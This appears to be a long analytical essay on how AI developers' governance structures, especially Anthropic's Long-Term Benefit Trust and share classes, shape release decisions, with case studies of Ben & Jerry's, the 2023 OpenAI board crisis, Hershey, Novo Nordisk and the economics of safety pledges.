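The financially disinterested trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors through a special class of stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust's purpose is to help ensure that managers responsibly balance the company's goals. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in 2023 that trustees, like directors, must use their powers to ensure that the company combines profit with its mission. The trustees' task is therefore no more precise than the directors'. Fried and Reiter call such people mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who can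 put the mission ahead of returns.

Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

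At first the trust could elect only a minority of the board, but its share grew to a majority. Anthropic called the design experimental and included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats.

Outsiders could not tell how strong this override was, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026. The company's certificate of incorporation contained no override at that time, loops found. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any provision for overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement. Even a forecaster who knew every trustee's views would not know how many stockholders it would take to remove the trustees'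 power.

### Five classes of stock

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October described five classes of common stock. Only Class A was for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

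| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors, with no vote on general matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
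| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sells 2 billion more Class A shares, that rises to about 12.05 billion. Based on figures in Financial Express, the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, roughly an eighth of the company's stock. They can vote those shares as individuals.

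Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven and has no say. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, added that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders.

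Anthropic's Class N shares become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. They are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint that company's directors.

A month before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described Class E as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, but the prospectus says only that the class votes on certain limited matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also reported that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

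### The seven seats on the board

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of the board's seven seats. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Class F and Class A stockholders elect them and a third director, whom Anthropic had not yet named in an early copy of the filing. With 50.1% of the votes, the founders decide all three elections.

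The trust elects the remaining directors. In early October, the directors it had elected were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, loops reported. By leaving it empty, the trustees had given up their majority, because their three directors could at best tie with the other three. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.

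Accounts of the new structure also disagree about one of the trust's four seats. The Straits Times assigns all four to the trust, while thezvi calls one of them "trickier". The prospectus supports The Straits Times, because it says that directors elected by the trust will be a majority of the authorized board, which means at least four of the seven seats. But it also says that the trust "generally" has the power to elect them, so there may be exceptions. If the founders have any say over the fourth seat, each side has three reliable directors, and the director in that seat decides close votes.

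The trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. KSL reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. Liddell and Narasimhan sit on a separate safety and risk committee.

### When the trust and the founders disagree

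If the founders want to release the finished model and the trustees want to withhold it, the trustees have to work through the directors they elect, and those directors have to exercise their own judgment. The trustees cannot order the company to do anything. They also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out.

If the Amodeis and the third director vote together for release, all four of the trust's directors must vote against it to stop them. Suppose each of the four has an 80% chance of voting against release, and they decide independently. The chance that all four do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the model will probably go on sale even though each of the trust's directors leans against it. The founders are in a much stronger position if they want to hold a model back, because they then need only one of the trust's four directors to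 join them. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the founders still win about 59% of the time.

Directors talk before they vote, so these percentages are only illustrative. The trustees can also replace a director who disagrees with them, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in that election. Given enough time, determined trustees could assemble four directors who would block the release and, if necessary, replace the chief executive.

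If thezvi is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust together, the founders' best response to opposition from the trust would be to win over the staff. A forecaster would therefore need to know what employees think, especially those who have pledged the most stock. Having given away much of their wealth, these employees may care a great deal about the mission, but they may also trust the founders' interpretation of it. OpenAI's staff had no such votes when they forced Altman's return in 2023. A formal vote at Anthropic would take time to organize, though, so the trust's directors might still delay a launch by a few weeks.

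The trustees may not be more cautious than the founders. thezvi describes the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. Trustees with backgrounds in health or economics might be more impressed than the founders by a model's benefits to patients. But they would struggle to force a release, because the founders manage the engineers who prepare the model and run its safety tests. In an ordinary disagreement, then, the best forecast is that the founders will get what they prefer. The trust matters most in a crisis, when the trustees are willing to replace directors.

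### When outside investors disagree with the founders

Anthropic considers models that generate images and video commercially attractive, but it has chosen not to build them so that it can use its computing capacity for research and safety. If investors proposed that the company start selling such models, the proposal would fail even with the support of every Class A share outside the founders' hands, because those shares carry less than 49.9% of the vote. The investors also could not replace the directors who opposed the idea, because the founders decide three of the board elections and the trust decides the others.

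In the earlier example from Hart and Zingales, shareholders sold to a bidder who planned to cut safety testing. At Anthropic, a bidder who bought every Class A share still could not elect a single director if the founders and the trust voted against it. Directors therefore have little reason to cut testing just to discourage a takeover.

Investors would gain influence if the founders' vote were tied. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. Under the rule that Libnanews described, the Class F votes would split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided that enough Class A holders voted. If 60% of the Class A votes favored the merger, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and stockholders would approve it. Ties will become more likely if one founder leaves, since the remaining six could split evenly without an abstention.

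Investors can also refuse to supply more money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It then raised about $118 billion by selling shares. It has committed roughly $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing capacity, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. The company can pay next year's bills without new money from investors. It may need more from them later, and buyers of new stock could then make faster releases a condition of investing. A forecast of how the founders will treat investors in 2027 may therefore be wrong for 2030, even if the same seven people still hold the votes.

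### After most of the founders have left

A founder loses membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" for removal, according to The Straits Times. The Class F share starts to expire once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. No other account of the prospectus confirms this timing. The change would take about a year and a half in all, but it might not begin for decades because the rule counts successors as well as founders.

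Class E shares expire with the founders' share, so the employees would lose their votes too. The trust would keep its majority of the board, and nobody could use the combined votes of founders and employees to overrule it. Class A holders would elect the other three directors and decide general matters.

KSL reported that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once favored such staggered boards to defend against hostile takeovers. With seven directors, the groups might have two, two and three members. If each group contained one of the investors' three seats, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and they would still be one vote short of a majority.

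If the board at that point split over a finished model, with the trust's four directors for delay and the investors' three for release, the release would be delayed. A forecaster trying to predict that decision would have to study a handful of trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose one another, and have published far less about AI than the founders have. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's worry about boards that choose their own successors would also apply in full, because no founders would be left to push back.

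Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. If someone not bound by the mission obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit. But they could strike a different balance, and the new owner could replace most of them.

### What Anthropic told investors about returns

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that go against its financial interests, even in the long term, and lower the value of Class A stock, The Straits Times reported. The warning about long-term interests is unusual because most companies that ask investors for patience promise that it will pay off eventually. Anthropic also said that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to NDTV Profit.

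Anthropic also warned that Class A holders cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have different interests from other stockholders, and their voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which drew on CNBC's coverage. Anthropic added that no public company had a directly comparable structure.

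The company also warned of the opposite danger, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Competition, the departure of senior people or very fast growth could pull it away from its mission and damage the culture it credits for its success. This would be mission drift, the gradual loss of a social purpose under commercial pressure.

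An investor who reads both warnings learns that Anthropic may give up profit for its mission, or give up some of its mission for profit. Companies include risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list whatever might happen without saying how likely it is. The warnings are therefore useful evidence of what directors are free to do, but weak evidence of which choice they will make.

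### Do concentrated votes make choices steadier?

At a company with ordinary voting rights, control changes as shares change hands. An investor who wants quick returns can buy a stake and campaign for new directors. At Anthropic, the same seven people would still direct the Class F vote even if every Class A share changed owners. The seven have also stayed together since they left OpenAI, while most of OpenAI's founders have since left it.

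Seven founders deciding by majority may be steadier than one controlling founder. Suppose each of Anthropic's founders has a 20% chance of coming to favor much faster releases within five years. If one person held all the votes, the chance of a change in policy would be 20%. If the seven make up their minds independently, the chance that at least four of them change is only about 3%, but if they always change their minds together, it is 20%. Some of them have known each other for more than a decade, two are siblings, and they read the same test results at work, so the chance is probably much closer to 20% than to 3%.

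When a few people hold concentrated voting power, an outsider's forecast also depends on how well she knows them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the arrangement could protect long-term research, but also that a small group's judgments about safety and access could shape the product for years. Investors as a group usually want higher returns, so their preferences are easy to guess. The preferences of seven people who say they want what is best for humanity are harder to guess, because that goal could justify almost any option.

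The founders have left more clues than most about how they would act. They limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, and they have published a Responsible Scaling Policy on when dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. Both statements suggest that the founders would delay a worrying model if a rival were six months behind. If the rival were about to launch, Amodei's promise still suggests a delay, but the prospectus may not.

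Unlike the trustees, the founders also have a financial stake in release decisions. Each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and all seven have pledged to give 80% of their stock to charity. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $200 million of the part they plan to keep, and their charities would lose about $800 million. A founder who believes the charities will do a great deal of good could treat the charities' loss as a reason to release.

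The structure probably makes Anthropic easier to forecast while the founders remain united, because outsiders can study seven people with a long public record and ignore most changes among investors. Forecasts based on the founders would quickly become unreliable if several of them left or fell out.

### The price of shares without control

Anthropic completed the offering on 20 November. The company and its founders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The total includes 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, and the proceeds were about $93.5 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Business partners bought another $26 billion of Class N stock.

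Anthropic first offered about 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The financial terms later changed, but the main voting terms stayed the same. Accounts of both the revised and the final prospectus give the founders 50.1% of the general vote and the trust a majority of the board.

Anthropic's share sale gave little sign that investors were reluctant to buy, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested beforehand that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some to discount the stock. Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American stock indexes were at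 seven-month lows.

Strong demand does not rule out a governance discount, because investors might have paid more for the same business with ordinary voting rights. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options, compared with the $2 trillion discussed in early October. Technology stocks fell during that time, which could explain the whole difference. A 5% governance discount would be worth about $75 billion, but it would be too small to detect given how much analysts disagreed. The Tech Portal cited estimates ranging from a fair value of $92 a share to a two-year target of $155.

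The Class N sale allows a more direct comparison, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and other partners paid $83 for shares without a vote, the same price the public paid for shares with one. The buyers apparently thought a Class A vote was worth almost nothing, which makes sense if it cannot change the result. But the partners also sell Anthropic chips and computing capacity, so they had other reasons to invest, and their shares gain a vote when sold to outsiders. Both classes also leave the founders and the trust in charge, so the equal prices don't measure how much investors would pay to end that control. If the founders gave up their Class F share early and the price of Class A stock jumped on the news, that would be better evidence.

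## How boards that can override investors have used that power

Anthropic's trustees can choose directors who will put the mission ahead of returns, but Fried and Reiter knew of no public breakdown in relations between the trustees and investors as of May 2026. Most of the evidence about what people with this power do in a serious dispute comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and from OpenAI in 2023.

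### Too little or too much

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, predicted "amoral drift", their term for mission drift at listed companies. Many critics of OpenAI and Anthropic expect the same drift at those two companies. They think mission guardians will do too little to prevent it, because founders, investors and staff with shares all want growth.

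Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen, but warn that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot remove guardians, and nobody can tie their pay to a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity, so they are free to act on their own reading of the mission, even a mistaken one. In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended.

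In the earlier example of the finished model, someone who expects drift will predict a release, with more confidence each year. Someone who worries about guardians doing too much will also allow for a small chance that the board suddenly withholds the model. The board might then lose control of the company, and its successors might release the model with weaker safeguards than the managers first proposed.

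### Why shareholders who care may still sell

In Hart and Zingales's model, a company can act cleanly or earn more by doing harm. Shareholders care about the harm, but only when they feel responsible for it. A shareholder who votes on the company's policy imagines that her vote will decide the matter, and she chooses the clean option if

π_clean > π_dirty − λ*d*

The two π terms are the profits from each option, *d* is the damage in money, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives the damage.

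In the earlier takeover example, shares trade at $100 and the bid is $120. Suppose that cutting the safety tests would do $100 of damage per share and that a shareholder's λ is 0.5, so she counts the damage as a $50 loss. In a vote she would keep the tests, because $100 is more than $120 − $50, and so would anyone with a λ above 0.2. But she would still sell to the bidder, because her few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome and so she doesn't feel responsible for it.

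A bidder who planned to restore the tests at a company that had cut them would lose money, paying about $120 a share for stock that would then be worth $100. Takeovers therefore push companies toward harm much more often than away from it. Hart and Zingales also thought that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize the share price, which could cause drift even without a bidder. An early draft, *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* (2016), said only that public companies may tend to behave less ethically over time.

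A founder who wants to prevent this can write the purpose into the charter, keep extra votes, or create a board that chooses its own successors, as a charity's does. All three take power from ordinary shareholders, and the last creates the kind of guardian that worries Fried and Reiter.

### Pressure from staff and suppliers

These remedies do little about the staff and suppliers whom *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls superstakeholders. A private AI developer is short of cash, so it pays both groups partly in shares. It also cannot easily replace its engineers or computing power.

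An employee who earns only a salary usually prefers a stable company, since she could lose her job if a risky plan fails and gains little if it succeeds. Shares give her a reason to want the risk, and a skilled AI engineer has less to fear from layoffs because other companies want to hire her. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, $1 million of shares would have grown to about $2.8 million over that year. When the board dismissed Altman a few months before the sale, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing the company at zero.

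Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier of its servers, which gave it more leverage than an ordinary shareholder, who can only sell or complain about a board's decision. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its access to those servers.

The chapter discusses paying staff in cash instead, funded by bonds that the company would not have to repay if it met social goals. But few investors would buy such bonds, and an AI developer needs billions of dollars. The other remedy it considers is tying pay to safety, but staff may learn to game the metrics used.

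### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

By 1999, shares of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics, had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board in which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two seats.

Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The independent directors were primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand, and they could block uses of the company's trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Licensing the sale of ice cream abroad is both an operating decision and a use of the trademark, so each side could claim authority over it. OpenAI's directors could face a similar problem when they decide which questions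 concern safety.

For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private, though the directors sometimes considered suing Unilever. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board's later court complaint, the directors objected that the closure would harm the local economy and violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

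The calm ended with a conflict over Avi Zinger, who had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, including the West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who also ran a nonprofit active on the issue, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020, the board told managers to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements.

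On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board disowned it the same day. Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell in particular places, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel too.

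Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% that month, cutting its market value by almost $10 billion. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, including a New York fund that held $111 million of its stock. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever had also published disappointing results in July, when commodity prices were rising, so neither figure measures the effect of the dispute alone.

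Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, which Fried and Reiter mention among the events of the conflict. A Reuters headline they cite linked his departure to Unilever's failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK and to the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz.

In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit from Zinger by transferring to him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. He could now sell the ice cream indefinitely because he no longer needed a license that the board might refuse to renew. The independent directors sued Unilever the next month and settled in December, when Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds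 from Palestinian farmers or helping them directly. In November 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement. Unilever denied this.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years on the board, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the two directors appointed by the parent company, although Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

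### Did the ice cream board defeat its own purpose?

Fried and Reiter consider this a clear case of double trouble, because the directors wanted to end the sales and instead made them permanent. Their conclusion is persuasive if the directors cared mainly about where people could buy the ice cream. If the directors cared more about ending their own company's part in the sales, they partly succeeded, since Zinger now runs a separate business. Fried and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

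The company's founding documents would have been a poor guide to the 2021 decision. They described a "nonpartisan" mission and listed priorities such as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk. Fried and Reiter argue that the decision on Israel was inconsistent with this mission. Mittal's other work would have been a better guide, but nobody could have known in 2000 that she would become chair.

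### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

On Friday 17 November, the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and removing him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as his temporary replacement. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

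On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. The remaining directors told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company with colleagues from OpenAI to lead a new AI research team.

By Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Wednesday the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the six directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat, though Altman regained his in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

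Those events are well documented, but their causes are less clear. The Harvard chapter suggests, explicitly as speculation, that staff and Microsoft forced the board to yield because they had so much money at stake and OpenAI could not operate without them. Fried and Reiter treat the dismissal as a second case of double trouble. The board nearly wiped out investors, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had motives other than safety, such as dislike of Altman.

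### What witnesses added in 2026

Several people involved in the dismissal testified in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner said the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She described a "pattern of behavior" by Altman that included problems with honesty, and said no single act had led to the decision. She also said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter.

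Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had set them out in a 52-page document. He testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, 93.5 The Lloyd reported. McCauley said smaller interactions had made her doubt whether she could trust Altman, according to Courthouse News. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's concern that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite.

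Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the directors told him little more than that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to disclose, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

This testimony makes it less likely that the board dismissed Altman over one dangerous model or a particular launch. Honesty and safety are hard to separate, though, because directors cannot judge whether a model is safe if they cannot trust the chief executive's account of it. Still, any board, even one that cared only about profit, might dismiss a chief executive it believed was misleading it. The dismissal is therefore weaker evidence about guardians who sacrifice profit for a mission than the arguments in the Harvard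 chapter and by Fried and Reiter require. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Toner, Murati and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility, so the questioning probably brought out more of what went wrong under Altman than of what went well.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a different reason for signing the staff letter. According to Sarkari Forms, she testified that she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She is only one of about 700 signatories, and many of the others had valuable shares to protect. Still, her testimony shows that employees who care about a company's mission may side with the chief executive against the board that is supposed to guard it, if they think the company will otherwise collapse.

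The claim that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe is also hard to test. Campbell said that OpenAI had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams and that about half of her own team left rather than take other jobs there. But Toner testified that safety had already lost priority as OpenAI added a for-profit business, which it did in 2019. If she is right, some of the decline came before the dismissal, and more might have followed even without it.

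### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Guardians can control a large company for decades without a severe conflict if their mission depends on its profits. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey with about 80% of the votes. The trustees choose their own successors and appoint every director, but their duty is to keep funding a school and its pupils. They would breach that duty by appointing directors who gave up profit for some other cause. Hershey is also a conventional Delaware corporation, so its directors must put shareholders first.

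Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, has a similar arrangement. Its controlling foundation appoints a majority of the directors. The foundation aims to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It needs the company's dividends to pay for its grants. The foundation's control rules out a hostile takeover, but the company still pursues profit much as its competitors do.

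The record of these companies suggests that protecting a board from investors does not by itself make a company hard to predict. Investors cannot replace Hershey's trustees, yet an outsider who predicts that Hershey will choose the more profitable of two products will usually be right. Hershey's response to a takeover offer is harder to predict, because the trustees may value control more than other shareholders do. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the trustees' own preferences can impose some costs on investors, and cite research that found such costs at Hershey.

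Charity-controlled companies such as Hershey may offer investors in OpenAI little reassurance. Hershey's profits fund a school, whereas a profitable AI model could harm the people OpenAI's foundation exists to benefit. The foundation's stake in OpenAI brings its interests somewhat closer to investors', which makes open conflict with them less likely but could also encourage the foundation to drift from its mission.

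### Forecasting after a long calm

By early 2021, Ben & Jerry's had gone about twenty years without a public break between its independent board and its owner. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a forecast. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year as a trial, that gives a 1 in 22 chance of a break in the following year, or about 5%.

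The estimate treats every year as an equally good test, but many of those years had no serious conflict. If the forecaster counts serious conflicts instead, and the Waterbury factory dispute is the only one she knows of, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance that the next one leads to a public break. The same history can therefore seem reassuring or worrying, depending on whether she counts years or conflicts. She also could not have counted the factory dispute at the time, since the directors first described it publicly when they sued in 2022.

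An AI developer's board is best judged by how often it has refused something its investors badly wanted. Years of agreement about small delays are weak evidence of how the board would react if one model were worth $50 billion. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, relations broke down when the board made a decision that the other side considered too damaging to accept.

A forecaster also has to predict whether a decision will last. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's guardians will withhold a very profitable model, and a 40% chance that their decision would survive a revolt by staff and suppliers. The chance that the model stays off the market is then 12%. OpenAI's legal documents gave its board the power to dismiss Altman, but an outsider needed other information to predict his return: how loyal the staff were, what they stood to lose, and that Microsoft was willing to hire them.

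Even a failed attempt to override investors can change later forecasts. At both companies, most of the directors who held this power lost their seats, within days at OpenAI and after more than four years at Ben & Jerry's. Anyone who had learned to predict the old directors then had to learn to predict the new ones.

Hart and Zingales's prediction and Fried and Reiter's warning can therefore both be right about the same company. Its decisions may follow the predicted drift in most years, while a rare confrontation accounts for most of a forecaster's largest errors. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another confrontation soon, because halting one developer's work does less good when rivals are close behind, and because engineers can take an abandoned project elsewhere. But they expect the risk to grow over the decades, as unknown successors replace those directors.

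### The case for guardians

Fried and Reiter found only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, that had profit-seeking investors, a mission sharply at odds with profit, and guardians of that mission whom the investors could not remove. Both suffered a public breakdown, but two cases cannot establish how common such breakdowns are. Both would fail 25% of the time if half of all such arrangements eventually failed, and about 6% of the time if only a quarter did. The cases also differ in important ways, since the Ben & Jerry's board had limited powers under a negotiated agreement, while OpenAI's directors controlled the whole business because it had begun as a charity.

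The public record probably also makes guardians look worse than they are. A lawsuit or a dismissal makes news, but outsiders may never hear when guardians persuade managers to drop a harmful plan. Possible examples are the Waterbury factory and the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, according to its chair's testimony.

Fried and Reiter agree that harm to investors does not by itself mean that guardians have failed, since investors in such a company have accepted that the mission may cost them money. The Harvard chapter quotes a former OpenAI director who defended the dismissal by saying that the mission comes first and that the board was trying to make the company better able to achieve it.

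van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, gives a more favorable account of the ice cream board. She found that the independent directors' control of their seats was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the social mission much better than contractual promises did. But she also thought that selling the company in 2000 had sealed its fate, and that market pressure leads companies with a social purpose to drift. She wrote before Magnum changed the board's rules. If the courts uphold those changes, control of the seats will have protected the mission for about 25 years, until a new owner found a way around it.

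Guardians may still be better for the public than a board that answers only to investors, even if they sometimes fail badly. An investor-controlled board would probably have closed the Waterbury factory if that saved money, and it would have had less reason to delay an AI model whose harm fell on outsiders. Fried and Reiter wrote that they do not know whether society benefits from having guardians at OpenAI.

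## What published safety commitments add to a charter

A duty to balance interests leaves the trade-off to the directors, who usually decide in private. A developer can tell outsiders more by publishing a safety policy that names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it will have in place before training or releasing a model with that capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best-known examples.

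Suppose a developer promises not to release any model with strong hacking skills until its safeguards stop 99% of testers' misuse attempts. If a finished model has those skills and its safeguards stop only 97%, an outsider can forecast a delay without knowing how much the directors care about investors. The promise works like the safety floor described earlier, as long as the company keeps it.

### When a pledge becomes expensive to keep

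Developers usually pledge to pause at a named capability when the pledge is easy to keep. The pledge can attract cautious engineers, reassure customers and persuade legislators that they need not act yet. By the time a model reaches that capability, the company already has most of those benefits, and a pause would cost it money and bring little further benefit.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best to follow when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in 1977 with examples such as a government that refuses to build flood defenses so that nobody will build houses on a flood plain. But once people live there, the government would rather protect them, and people who foresee this build their houses anyway.

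Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model in breach of its pledge, and would lose $5 billion if someone enforced the pledge. The loss could include fines, resignations and canceled contracts. If the chance of enforcement is 30%, the expected penalty is $1.5 billion, which is less than the gain, so a company that cares only about money breaks the pledge. At 50%, the expected penalty is $2.5 billion, and the company keeps it. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of enforcement is 40%.

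If a rival launched and waiting would let it take many of the developer's customers, the gain from releasing now might rise to $4 billion, and the developer would then keep its pledge only if the chance of enforcement exceeded 80%. The company could also rewrite its policy before the release so that the release technically complies. If that reduced the penalty to $1 billion, even certain enforcement would not outweigh the original $2 billion gain.

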